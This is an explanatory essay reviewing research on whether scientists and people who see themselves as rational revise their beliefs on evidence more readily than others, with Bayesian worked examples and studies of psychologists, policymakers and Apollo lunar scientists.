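# Do people who identify as scientific or rational change their minds on evidence more readily than others?

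## What does it mean to change one's mind on evidence, and how is it measured?

Belief updating is the change in a person's confidence in a claim after they receive evidence about it. Psychologists, economists and political scientists study it with surveys and experiments. Scientists, members of sceptics' groups and people who call themselves rationalists often see their opinions as provisional and expect to drop them when the evidence goes against them. It is harder than it looks to test whether they do so more readily than other people.

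The phrase "people who identify as scientific or rational" covers three overlapping groups. The first is people trained and employed as scientists, whatever they think of themselves. The second is people in any occupation who call themselves rational, objective or scientifically minded. The third is people who score high on a trait that psychologists connect with open-mindedness, such as actively open-minded thinking (AOT), a questionnaire measure of how much someone values looking for opposing evidence and revising beliefs. A result about one group can't be assumed to hold for the others. For example, a finding that high AOT scorers update more would not show that physicists do, without evidence that physicists also score high.

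Measuring whether people change their minds "more readily than others" also requires a comparison group. Researchers who follow psychologists as replication results come in can learn whether psychologists change their views, and how far. To learn whether psychologists change their views more than other people do, they would have to show other people the same results. In the blog post *“Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm” (PMRP)*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan, who studies how political groups handle evidence, calls one common design plainly invalid. In that design, researchers give liberals evidence that nuclear power is safe, give conservatives evidence that humans are warming the climate, and compare how much each group changes its views. The comparison fails because nobody knows whether the two sets of evidence were equally strong. Comparing scientists who read a journal article with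 laypeople who read a headline would fail for the same reason.

### Bayes' rule and the size of a shift

Even identical evidence should not move everyone by the same amount, and a rule of probability theory shows why. Call a person's confidence before the evidence the prior and the confidence afterwards the posterior. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, with confidence written as odds, is then a single multiplication:

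prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

Suppose a school tests whether a new teaching method raises exam scores, using a trial that would come out positive 80% of the time if the method works and 20% of the time if it does not. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4. A doubter who gave the method a 20% chance of working held odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by 4 gives even odds, or 50%. A supporter who started at 80% held odds of 4 to 1 and ends at 16 to 1, or about 94%. Both updated exactly as Bayes' rule requires, but the doubter moved 30 percentage points and the supporter about 14.

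| Confidence before | Odds before | Odds after | Confidence after | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 4 to 99 | 3.9% | 2.9 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 4 to 4 | 50% | 30 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 30 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 14 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 396 to 1 | 99.7% | 0.7 |

The raw shift is therefore a poor measure of open-mindedness, and can even rank people backwards. Someone who starts at 20% and stops at 40% has moved 20 points, more than the supporter's 14, but has still responded too little to the trial. Dividing posterior odds by prior odds gives a fairer score, because it recovers the weight the person in effect gave the evidence. That weight is 4 for both the doubter and the supporter, and about 2.7 for the person who stopped at 40%. Researchers who know the likelihood ratio can also compute a Bayesian benchmark, the posterior that probability theory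 gives for a stated prior and stated evidence, and check whether a person fell short of it or overshot.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. Bayes' rule determines how much a person should change a belief given that ratio, but not what the ratio should be. It is easy to calculate for a trial with known error rates, whereas two careful people may assign different ratios to the same newspaper report about gun laws. Little and Nunnari (2025) point out in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that an observer who knows only a person's prior and posterior cannot tell whether the change was rational.

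### When a small shift is reasonable and a large one is a fault

A person who barely changes their mind may simply distrust the source, which can be a legitimate reason to update less. Suppose the doubter thinks there is an even chance that the school botched its trial so badly that the result was a coin toss. A positive result now has a 65% probability if the method works (half of 80% plus half of 50%) and 35% if it does not. The likelihood ratio drops from 4 to just under 1.9, so she should go from 20% to about 32%, where a trusting reader would go to 50%. Druckman and McGrath (2018) use this point to challenge a popular interpretation of polls on global warming in their working paper on American opinion, *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*. Republicans who dismiss a statement of scientific consensus may be protecting a belief they like, but they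 may also respond this way because they are trying to get the answer right and have little faith in climate scientists.

Another good reason not to change one's mind is having already taken the evidence into account. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, describes a hypothetical experiment in which three Democrats and three Republicans read a study on human-caused climate change and agree that it has a likelihood ratio of 3. Two of the Republicans had read the study before, so their priors already reflect it. For them, the likelihood ratio on a second reading is 1, and their beliefs do not change. The third Republican goes from 1% to 3%. The Democrats, who are new to the study and start nearer the middle, rise by 6 to 27 points. The gap between the party averages widens from 38 points to about 55, though nobody has treated the evidence unfairly. Scientists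 are more likely than most people to have already seen the relevant studies, so an experimenter who shows a specialist an old result and records no change has learned very little about that specialist's open-mindedness.

People can also change their minds too much. Druckman and McGrath describe an experiment in which people who watched a video promoting a climate conspiracy theory became less inclined to believe that scientists agree on the human causes of warming. The effect was similar for liberals and conservatives. Other researchers found that people believe more firmly in climate change on unusually warm days. If we measured only how far their beliefs moved, these people would seem flexible, even though they gave a video or a warm day too much weight as evidence.

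People's answers can also shift without a change of mind. Participants who have just read a passage, and who can guess why the experimenter is asking the same question again, may change their answer to please the experimenter. Social pressure can also discourage people from admitting a change of mind. Kahan reports the objection that when experiments ask people for their opinion on a heated issue immediately before showing them contrary evidence, participants may feel they must deny that anything has swayed them, for fear that their first opinion will look uninformed.

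### Motivated reasoning and myside bias

Motivated reasoning is judging evidence by whether one likes its conclusion. The motive can be self-esteem, money or loyalty to a group, among others, and the person is usually unaware of it. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review of the field, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) add that people who reason this way still want to look rational to themselves, so they find respectable-sounding grounds for the conclusion they wanted. This is one reason to be wary of anyone's own report that they are objective.

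Myside bias is the tendency to seek, weigh or produce evidence in favour of the side one already holds. People who list reasons on a controversial issue typically give more for their own side than for the other. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) reviews one study in which people could readily give opposing reasons once the researchers explicitly asked for them. The bias does not require a strong wish, since Nickerson found it even where people had no stake in the answer.

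Myside bias and motivated reasoning both distort the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, which is the weight given to new evidence. A person with myside bias weighs evidence partly by how well it fits what they already believe. Kahan notes that someone who weighs it entirely this way will never change position, whatever the evidence, while someone who does so only partly will reach the truth slowly. A motivated reasoner weighs evidence by how welcome its conclusion would be. The two are hard to tell apart because people mostly believe what they would like to be true. One way to separate them is to change which conclusion is welcome while keeping the evidence the same. Kahan and several colleagues did this by telling some participants about geoengineering, a technological fix that would make limits on industry's emissions less necessary. People with pro-market values, who lean towards climate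 scepticism, then rated the evidence for global warming as much stronger. People with anti-market values found it less convincing than similar people who had read about the need for tighter emission limits. Prior belief alone would not predict either result.

### What the measures capture and what they miss

Researchers have no agreed way to measure any of this. The best illustration is Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right...*, a study designed jointly by researchers who disagreed about whether conservatives, political extremists or no particular group is more rigid. They listed 44 ways the literature had measured rigidity and removed every one that any member of the team thought flawed, confounded or irrelevant. The only measure left was change in belief after evidence.

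Most of what psychologists know about actively open-minded thinking (AOT) and intellectual humility (recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong) comes from questionnaires, which are cheap to run. But a respondent who agrees that people should revise their beliefs has endorsed an ideal and may not live by it. The wording of the items can also favour one group. Bowes and colleagues mention that typical dogmatism scales, which many researchers treat as politically neutral, include items with ideological content. A scale full of admiring statements about science would favour scientists in the same way.

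A second group of tasks measures how people test a hypothesis. In the best-known one, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960, the experimenter presents the numbers 2-4-6 and participants try to discover the rule behind them by proposing further triplets. Most people guess something like "successive even numbers" and then propose only triplets that fit their guess. If the real rule is any three rising numbers, the experimenter says yes every time and they never find out that they are wrong. Nickerson also reports Wetherick's early objection that the experimenter cannot see what a participant intends. Someone who proposes 3-5-7 may be hoping to confirm "numbers going up by two" or trying to rule out "even numbers going up". Another limitation is that the task is about how people search for evidence, so it cannot show how they respond to unwelcome evidence they did not look for,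 least of all about something they care about.

Ratings of a study's quality get closer to that. In the classic 1979 version, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment summaries of studies on whether it deters crime, holding the methods constant and varying the results. Each side rated the studies that agreed with it as stronger. This pattern need not be a bias, because someone with a well-founded belief has some reason to doubt a study that contradicts it, just as a physicist rightly doubts a student's experiment that shows energy coming from nowhere. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the standard designs often cannot support the causal conclusion that researchers draw from them. Some newer designs do better. In one described by Hutmacher and colleagues, Celniker and Ditto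 recorded what participants believed about a policy and, separately, whether they supported it, then had them judge a study's methods either knowing or not knowing its results. Both beliefs and preferences affected the judgments. Even so, a low rating doesn't show that someone refused to update, since a reader can think a study mediocre and still shift a little because of it.

Bowes and colleagues measured how people's confidence changed after they saw evidence. Participants rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, read a short piece of supporting evidence with a named source, and rated the statements again. The score was the second rating minus the first. The team paired each left-friendly statement with a right-friendly one and chose sources that both sides trusted about equally. In the first of their two studies, of 2,455 Americans, between 58% and 68% of people moved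 towards the evidence, depending on the topic, and between 18% and 25% moved away from it.

The researchers acknowledge that people who already agree with a statement have little room to move up, and that people who disagree may go along with it to please the experimenter. The difference between two ratings also doesn't account for where a person started, a problem listed in the table above, although the researchers did run extra analyses that allowed for initial belief. And since a sentence reporting that some university "has found" something has no definite likelihood ratio, nobody can say whether a shift of 20 points was too much or too little. The design can therefore compare groups, but it cannot show that either group updated well.

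To judge whether people update their beliefs correctly, experimenters may use artificial evidence, such as a message with a known probability of being true, so that a correct posterior exists. For example, *Bayesian or biased?*, by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, takes people's beliefs about political questions after they receive new information and compares them with an unbiased Bayesian benchmark. Little and Nunnari, reviewing studies with a right answer, report that participants generally move in the correct direction but not by the correct amount. They also rightly point out that little information outside a laboratory comes with a stated probability of being true.

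A person's score depends on the task. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in experiments, sports betting and financial markets that people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence. The same people would look stubborn in a study that used only strong evidence and gullible in one that used only weak evidence. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that participants given the same signals reacted too little when asked what underlying state the signals pointed to, and too much when asked to forecast a future outcome. Comparing groups therefore requires giving them the same question and evidence of the same strength.

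Little and Nunnari try to test how people learn from realistic information without needing a known likelihood ratio. Their test relies on the principle that the order in which information arrives should not affect a rational learner's final belief. In their first experiment, people read arguments about real American ballot measures and learned which party's politicians supported them, in varying order. Participants rated arguments that suited their party as more persuasive, which studies that rely on ratings usually treat as a sign of bias, but the order had no effect. In a second experiment, the researchers assigned people to argue for or against a measure. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people arguing for the measure were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people arguing against it. The difference was nearly 12% among those who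 knew their side from the start.

Party, strength of party attachment and prior opinion made little difference to these patterns, and Little and Nunnari tentatively conclude that the situation matters more than personal traits. They did not measure scientific training or self-image, so their conclusion may not apply to those traits. But it is consistent with the results of Bowes and colleagues, who found that only about a quarter of the variation in shifts came from stable differences between people. Someone who moved a long way on one statement was only somewhat more likely to move a long way on the next. Any advantage that scientists or self-described rationalists have would have to be part of that quarter.

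## Do scientists change their beliefs when new results come in, and more than other people do?

Since the mid-2010s, psychologists in laboratories around the world have been repeating well-known psychology experiments together, running the same procedure and pooling their data. In the first three of these efforts, the Many Labs projects, 55% of 51 prominent findings replicated, which gave anyone who had trusted the original reports a reason to reconsider. The new samples were also large enough to calculate roughly how much each person should have changed their beliefs, so the replications are a good test of whether scientists change their minds when new results come in.

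### Psychologists before and after replications

McDiarmid (2021), in the dissertation *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, tested whether 1,096 psychologists changed their beliefs after replication results came in. He recruited them at conferences and through professional mailing lists, and all were graduate students or more senior. Each read short summaries of three published social psychology findings that large projects were about to repeat. One summary described an experiment by Huang, Tse and Cho, who asked 180 people in the United States and Hong Kong to mark on a map of a fictional city where a rich or a poor person might live. Americans placed the rich person further north than the poor one, and people in Hong Kong did the opposite.

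Participants then estimated the size of the effect and how likely it was to be more than trivial. They estimated size as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). McDiarmid counted anything below 0.1 as trivial. A year to a year and a half later, once the replication results were public, the same people read summaries of them and gave both estimates again. McDiarmid reminded them of the original findings but not of their own earlier answers. Of the 1,820 people who completed the first survey, 482 did not take the second, and those who returned may have cared more about replication than those who did not.

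To work out how far each person should have moved, McDiarmid turned their two answers into a bell curve of the effect sizes they thought possible. His worked example is a participant whose best guess is 0.25 and who is 85% sure that the effect exceeds 0.1. A bell curve centred on 0.25 has 85% of its area above 0.1 only if its standard deviation is about 0.145, so that curve is the participant's prior. The replication then finds an effect of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. The standard error expresses how uncertain the replication result is, and it shrinks as samples grow. Probability theory combines the two by taking a weighted average, where each weight is one divided by the square of the uncertainty:

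weight of the prior: 1 / 0.145² ≈ 48

weight of the replication: 1 / 0.05² = 400

combined estimate: (48 × 0.25 + 400 × 0.05) / 448 ≈ 0.07

The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 1/√448, or about 0.047. The threshold of 0.1 is about 0.6 standard deviations above the estimate, and 27% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. A participant who began 85% sure of a non-trivial effect should therefore end up 27% sure.

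McDiarmid did this calculation for every participant and every finding. Two people could read the same replication and need to adjust their confidence in opposite directions, because one had started out more confident. Confidence should have fallen in 1,285 cases and risen in 898.

| What the replication called for | Average confidence before | Average confidence after | Bayesian benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
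| Less confidence | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| More confidence | 68% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists changed their beliefs in the right direction after both encouraging and disappointing replications, and by a large amount after the disappointing ones. But they moved only about 60% of the way to the benchmark when they should have lost confidence, and about 40% when they should have gained it. The shortfall looks worse in terms of odds. Based on the averages, the disappointing replications should have cut the odds of an effect by a factor of about 30, but the psychologists cut them by a factor of about 4. The encouraging ones should have multiplied the odds by about 18, but the psychologists roughly doubled them.

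### Were they stubborn, or did they doubt the replications?

The benchmark assumes that participants trusted the replications completely, and a psychologist can have good reasons not to. The replicators might have used a computer screen where the original experimenters used paper, or tested people in another country. For the map experiment, the original researchers warned that showing the map on an upright screen might interfere with the effect, since people associate "up" with "good". If the participant in the worked example thinks such changes make the replication a looser test, she might treat its uncertainty as twice as large. The weight of the replication then falls from 400 to 100, and the right posterior is 57%, not 27%. If she goes from 85% to 57%, she has responded correctly given that judgment, but in McDiarmid's table she would count as having moved too little.

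McDiarmid tried to allow for this by looking only at cases where participants had rated the replication as high in quality and only slightly different from the original. Participants' confidence moved further in these cases but still fell short of the benchmark, dropping to 17% where the benchmark was 4% and rising to 83% where it was 98%. So distrust seems to explain part of the shortfall. It may explain more than this check shows, because the quality scale had only three steps and someone who chose "high quality" could still have doubts.

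The bell curve is another assumption. If people's real priors were narrower than the curves McDiarmid drew for them, they were right to move less. He calculates that the priors would have to be about 2.75 times narrower for the shortfall to vanish, which he thinks is implausible. He also could not measure some distortions. Psychologists are unusually likely to guess that a study is about belief change, and they may have moved further than they otherwise would to look unbiased. But they read only summaries, and might have found more to criticise in the full papers.

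McDiarmid also looked for motivated reasoning and found little sign of it. In the first survey, he randomly assigned some participants to read the replication plans and rate their quality, before anybody outside the projects knew the results. If psychologists protect their beliefs by finding fault with unwelcome studies, the strongest believers should have lowered their ratings once they saw the replications fail. Believers were slightly less likely than others to raise their ratings, but the pattern was weak and disappeared when he analysed the data in other ways. He found no link between prior belief and a tendency to discover new differences between the replication and the original. His data do not rule out a small effect of this kind.

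The same participants had also predicted how they would respond to six possible results, from an effect in the wrong direction to a very large one. McDiarmid expected them to change their beliefs less than they predicted. In the dissertation, they changed them more. Their confidence fell to 28% when they had forecast 31%, and rose to 80% when they had forecast 70%. The study later appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, and UC Merced's news item on that version, *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists' Beliefs in New Study* (2021), reports that the psychologists predicted their own changes accurately. The two accounts differ on whether the psychologists changed their beliefs more than they predicted, but both indicate that they changed them at least about as much. At least on this kind of question, psychologists seem to know roughly how open to evidence they are.

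McDiarmid tested three possible reasons why some people changed their beliefs more than others. Participants had rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted each finding to hold up. Those with a stronger wish lost more confidence after a bad replication, mainly because they had started out more confident. Among people who began equally confident, those who wanted the finding to be true ended very slightly more confident, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Self-rated expertise in confirmation bias and motivated reasoning made no difference to how much people updated (a standardised coefficient of 0.009, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Intellectual humility, measured by questionnaire, went with slightly more updating (0.086).

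### Researchers who collect the data themselves

Running a replication can confront scientists with contrary evidence more directly than reading a summary a year later. *How do scientists update their beliefs?* (Protzko and Simons, 2019) described a study of scientists taking part in one or more of six multi-laboratory replication projects. The scientists stated their belief in the original effect and estimated its size before collecting data, after learning their own laboratory's results, and again after learning everyone else's. This design can show whether people give too much weight to data they gathered themselves.

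The results, from 214 scientists, appear in a later conference abstract, *How do Researchers Update Their Beliefs?* These scientists changed their beliefs too much, the reverse of what McDiarmid found. The problem seems to be how they treated statistical significance. By convention, a result is statistically significant if data at least that extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no effect. When a result was not significant, the scientists' belief in the hypothesis fell sharply, and the size of the effect in the data made little difference.

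An invented example shows why that is a mistake. The participant from the previous example expects an effect of 0.25 and is 85% sure that it is above 0.1. Suppose she runs the experiment in her own laboratory with 40 people in each of two groups, and finds an effect of 0.25. With so few people the standard error is about 0.22, so the result is not significant. But it matches her prediction, so her confidence should rise to about 89%. A scientist who reads "not significant" as "no effect" would drop the hypothesis because of data that slightly support it.

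The abstract gives no figures for the size of the overshoot, so its finding is hard to weigh against McDiarmid's much fuller report. The two findings may be compatible. Augenblick and colleagues found, in different settings, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. One laboratory's data are weak evidence, while the replications that McDiarmid's participants read about combined data from thousands of people. This can only partly explain the difference, though, because Protzko and Simons also questioned their scientists after all the laboratories had reported.

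In another project, teams of researchers analysed the same data to find out whether religious people report greater well-being. According to *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* (2024), 74% of the teams thought the link likely before they saw the data, and 95% did afterwards. Confidence rose in 45% of the teams, fell in 10% and did not change in 45%. The teams answered on a four-point scale, so a team that already "strongly agreed" could not go up, and small changes would not register. The project shows researchers willing to move towards a result they had computed themselves, but because most of them expected that result, it is weak evidence of how they respond to results that contradict their expectations.

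### Adding up a mixed set of results

Scientific evidence often comes from several studies that disagree. In *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023) asked psychologists to imagine that an earlier experiment had supported a theory and that they were 50% confident in it. Four new experiments then tested the theory, and between none and all of them produced significant results. The psychologists estimated how likely the theory was to be true in light of these results. The study surveyed 505 researchers, editors and reviewers in 2014 and another 1,334 researchers in 2022.

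In the 2022 version, the researchers learned everything they needed for an exact answer. If the theory was true, each experiment had a 50% chance of a significant result (its statistical power), and if it was false the chance was 5%. A significant result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.50/0.05, or 10. The likelihood ratio of a non-significant one is 0.50/0.95, about 0.53, so it cuts the odds only by about half. Two successes and two failures give

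10 × 10 × 0.53 × 0.53 ≈ 28

which takes even odds to 28 to 1, or 97%. The successes count for far more than the failures because a true theory will often fail an experiment with 50% power, while a false one will seldom pass.

| Significant results out of four | Bayesian benchmark | Average answer in 2022 | Halfway between 50% and the share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 24% | 25% |
| 1 | 59% | 34% | 37.5% |
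| 2 | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 61% | 62.5% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 71% | 75% |

The researchers became more confident as the successes added up, but by much less than they should have. Two successes out of four are excellent evidence for the theory, yet the average researcher who saw them became slightly more doubtful than before. Van den Akker and colleagues say in their abstract that many researchers overestimate the evidence for a theory when at least one result is significant, but with the 50% power they set in 2022, the averages show underestimation. If the power had been 80%, failures would have counted more heavily against the theory. The correct answer after one success would then have been about 1%, and the researchers' answers in those cases would have been overestimates.

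The last column of the table uses a rule of thumb that fits the averages well, which is to go halfway from the starting 50% to the share of experiments that succeeded. Van den Akker and colleagues compared each person's answers with this rule, two simpler ways of counting votes, and Bayes' rule. Only 1.6% of people in 2014 and 2.2% in 2022 clearly followed Bayes' rule, while about a fifth went halfway. In 2014 and 2022 respectively, 45% and 47% did not clearly fit any of the four patterns, and a further 18% and 25% gave answers that did not rise consistently with the number of successes. So about 2% is a fair measure of how rarely psychologists do the Bayesian calculation, but most of the others did not follow another recognisable method.

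Some of their caution is sensible. Researchers know that colleagues can try several analyses until one gives a significant result, which is known as p-hacking. If p-hacking raises a false theory's chance of success from 5% to 25%, a success has a likelihood ratio of only 2, and two successes out of four should leave a reader about 64% confident. That is much closer to the researchers' average of 47%. In 2022 more than a third of the participants said that they had p-hacking in mind, and they gave lower answers. But when the team told half of the participants that the experimenters had published their analysis plans in advance, which is meant to prevent p-hacking, their answers were no different from the other half's. Van den Akker and colleagues suggest that psychologists do not trust such plans to work. Many participants may also have settled on a rule for counting successes and paid little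 attention to anything else.

Researchers with longer publication records gave slightly more accurate answers in 2014 but not in 2022, although more experienced scientists might be expected to do better if scientific training taught people to weigh evidence correctly. Self-rated knowledge of statistics had no reliable link with accuracy in either year. The exercise was artificial, and 39% of the 2022 participants said they would have wanted more information, which someone reading four real papers would have had.

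### Scientists and other people on the same task

Everyone in the studies so far was a researcher, so comparing them with other people would require a group from another study. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* (2013) includes an experiment with 73 online workers, all with at least a master's degree in a social science. They read about a finding on wealth inequality from a prestigious journal, and then about a failed replication. Their belief in the finding fell more if the replication had appeared in the same journal than if it had appeared in a lower-ranked one. Comparing that fall with the 35-point drop among McDiarmid's psychologists after disappointing replications would not show which group is more open-minded, because the two groups saw different evidence, as in Kahan's example of liberals and conservatives. The online workers read a general description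 of one failed replication, whereas the psychologists saw effect sizes and margins of error from very large samples. People with a master's degree in a social science also don't represent the public well.

Very few studies give scientists and non-scientists the same task. An early one, *Psychology of the scientist* (Mahoney and DeMonbreun, 1977), compared 30 scientists with PhDs and 15 conservative Protestant ministers. Participants solved problems by proposing experiments to test their own hypotheses, much as in Wason's 2-4-6 task. The study focused mainly on how often people proposed experiments that could only confirm what they already thought. The scientists did not reason significantly better than the ministers. The ministers also waited longer before offering a hypothesis and ran more experiments on each one.

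Mahoney described the result more strongly in another paper that year, *Publication Prejudices* (1977), which is mainly about bias in peer review. Both groups tended to look for confirmation, he wrote, but the ministers, whom he called relatively uneducated, used disconfirming logic almost twice as often as the scientists. He also mentioned a survey he ran with Kimper, in which over half of a national sample of scientists did not recognise this basic form of disproof as valid: if the theory is true, this will happen; it did not happen; so the theory is false.

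The study comparing scientists with ministers is too small to be strong evidence. With groups of 30 and 15, it had a good chance of detecting only a difference of at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. The scientists could have been moderately better or worse than the ministers without the study showing it. Fifteen clergymen of one religious outlook also don't represent non-scientists in general. Like Wason's task, this one measured how people search for evidence, not how they respond to it.

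*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) came much closer to a fair test. Vivalt and Coville questioned 400 people, most of them at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About 39% were researchers, 40% were "policy practitioners" such as aid agency staff, and 21% were policymakers, mostly officials in government agencies. They then ran the same experiment with 1,029 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. All the groups stated their beliefs before and after seeing the same kind of evidence.

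Participants considered two programmes that pay families or feed pupils so that more children go to school. They imagined a place where 90% of children were already enrolled and spread probability over a range of possible effects, from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 10. The researchers then showed them two results and asked them to imagine that these were replications. Each person's results depended on their own first guess. Someone who expected a rise of 2 points might see results of 1 and 4, which average slightly more than 2, or 0 and 3, which average slightly less. The researchers also randomly varied how precise the results appeared. Everyone's evidence lay at the same distance from their own first guess, so no one had more room to move than anyone else.

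Vivalt and Coville summarised each response with a number, k, which is the share of the distance from the old estimate to the new data that a person covers:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (new data − old estimate)

k measures how far a person moves toward the new data, from 0 (ignoring them) to 1 (adopting them completely). The Bayesian value of k depends on how sure the person was beforehand and how precise the data are. In McDiarmid's worked example, it would be 400/448, or 0.89.

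By this measure, the researchers moved less than the public. After disappointing results, they covered 13 to 16 percentage points less of the distance than the online workers, depending on how many odd answers Vivalt and Coville left out. After encouraging results, the gap was smaller, at 5 to 10 points, and a third version of the comparison showed no clear gap. The practitioners also moved less than the online workers, while the policymakers moved about as much.

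Vivalt and Coville point out that this need not count against scientists, since researchers who already know the literature on a programme have good reason to change their beliefs less when they see two more studies. Across the sample, people who said they were more familiar with a programme typically did change less. It is fairer to compare each person with their own Bayesian benchmark, which accounts for how sure they were to begin with. The researchers' shortfall from that benchmark was between 1 and 10 points larger than the online workers', and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero.

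The study also measured two errors. The first was updating more on good news than on bad. The median researcher did this less than the median online worker or policymaker, and the bias was not statistically significant among researchers, but the differences between the groups were not significant either. The second was giving too little weight to how precise a result was. The estimates of this error were identical for researchers and online workers. People who knew the programmes very well may have been somewhat better at this, but Vivalt and Coville treat that as only suggestive. With these errors, a typical respondent who read six studies in turn would end up believing that a programme raised enrolment by 4.5 points, compared with 4.1 for a Bayesian with the same starting point. The respondent would also be much too sure of that estimate.

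The groups differed mainly in their starting beliefs. Policymakers expected the largest effects and were surer of them than researchers were, although they knew less about the programmes. All the groups made similar errors with new evidence, so Vivalt and Coville suspect that their starting beliefs differed because they had previously seen different evidence, not because they processed it differently. If that is right, scientists could hold better-informed beliefs than other people without being more willing to change them.

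This comparison is uncertain because the measure was noisy. The results people saw differed from their own estimates by only half a point on average, and they answered in steps of one point, so a small slip with the sliders could produce an absurd value of k. Only 55% of the professionals' answers, and 44% of the online workers', gave a k between 0 and 1. Vivalt and Coville acknowledge that they might have missed small differences between the groups.

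The groups also took the survey under different conditions. Trained interviewers questioned the professionals in person or by video, whereas the online workers answered alone for $1.50, which should have helped the professionals. But the online workers also had to pass a test that the professionals did not. They answered questions about the weather, received new information and answered again. To weed out inattentive people, the study excluded most of those whose answers moved in an illogical direction or too far. Of the 1,675 workers who took the survey, 1,029 remained. The online group had therefore already shown that they could revise a belief sensibly on an easy question, and a random sample of the public might well have compared less favourably with the researchers.

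The experiment also did not test how well participants judge the quality of a study, a skill that scientists might be expected to have. Vivalt and Coville gave no details about where or how the imaginary studies took place, so that participants could not discount a result for reasons the researchers could not measure. This was necessary for a clean test, but it meant that participants only had to combine numbers. A trained researcher reading a real paper would first ask whether the control group was adequate or whether the study measured the right outcome, while a lay reader might not know to ask. If scientific training helps people change their minds when they should, it may do so mainly by helping them judge how strong the evidence is.

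## Do scientists give up theories of their own?

The psychologists in McDiarmid's study were judging findings that other people had published. Giving up your own theory is harder, since you may also lose your reputation and years of work. In principle, good scientists do it anyway. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that scientists should try to refute their theories, because no number of successful predictions can prove a general theory, while one sound counterexample can refute it. In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the sociologist Robert Merton counted organised scepticism among the norms of science, meaning that colleagues test every claim against logic and evidence before they accept it. The textbook chapter *Confirmation Bias and Organized Skepticism* explains that Merton thought individual scientists could be as passionate as they liked, provided that their peers checked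 their work.

The physicist Max Planck was less hopeful. He wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it, not because it wins them over. The historian Thomas Kuhn gave reasons to expect something similar. He argued that most scientists spend their careers solving problems within a framework they take for granted, and very few are prepared to help overthrow it. He also thought supporters of rival frameworks can barely understand each other's terms.

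### The Apollo moon scientists

The Apollo programme offered a rare chance to watch scientists with rival theories receive new data. Before the first landing in 1969, they disagreed about where the Moon had come from, and astronauts were about to bring back rocks. Ian Mitroff, an engineer by training who worked at the University of Pittsburgh's business school, interviewed more than 40 of these scientists four times each between missions. The American Institute of Physics archive guide, *Ian I. Mitroff interviews with lunar scientists, 1969-1972* (2008), lists 271 interviews. Mitroff explains in *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research* that he wanted to know whether some scientists had committed themselves so firmly before Apollo 11 that they would resist whatever the data showed.

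He asked the scientists which of their colleagues were least likely to change their views because of the Apollo data, and they kept naming the same three. All three were theorists who drew bold conclusions from incomplete data. Their colleagues considered them abrasive, but also among the most creative people in the field. Over three years, the other scientists saw almost no change in the three theorists' positions.

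This evidence is weaker than it sounds because it comes from colleagues' perceptions. Mitroff studied these three because their peers had already called them immovable, and people who expect a colleague to be stubborn can easily miss a small concession.

Mitroff's paper doesn't report that the experimentalists changed their minds while the theorists dug in, as a popular retelling of the study claims. The measurements of how beliefs changed are in other publications, such as *On Evaluating the Scientific Contribution of the Apollo Moon Missions*, and the ratings in this paper don't favour the experimentalists. The scientists rated themselves and five colleagues on a seven-point scale from rigid to flexible. On average, they rated only themselves as markedly flexible. They rated two of the three stubborn theorists "moderately rigid" and placed the third in the middle. They also gave a rating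 of "moderately rigid" to the one out-and-out experimentalist on the list, whom they considered typical of the lunar programme.

*Confirmation Bias and Organized Skepticism* summarises a later survey of American scientists by Anderson and colleagues, which found a similar gap. The respondents endorsed Merton's norms, admitted that they did not always follow them, and believed that other scientists followed them even less.

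It is also unclear how far the lunar scientists should have changed their minds. The main theories of the Moon's origin were that it had split off from the Earth, been captured by it, or formed beside it. According to a NASA bibliography, the Apollo samples confirmed none of them. Gainor writes in *Apollo's scientific bounty gives good reasons to go back to the Moon* that scientists were still arguing vigorously when the last astronauts came home in 1972, and reached a consensus only in 1984, on a fourth theory involving a giant impact. Data that fit all the existing theories badly should make their supporters less confident, but give them little reason to switch to another. On other questions the evidence was clearer. In *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the Apollo explorations, the geochemist Gerald Wasserburg, one of Mitroff's interviewees, comments that working out how the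 Moon had evolved required most investigators to change their approach.

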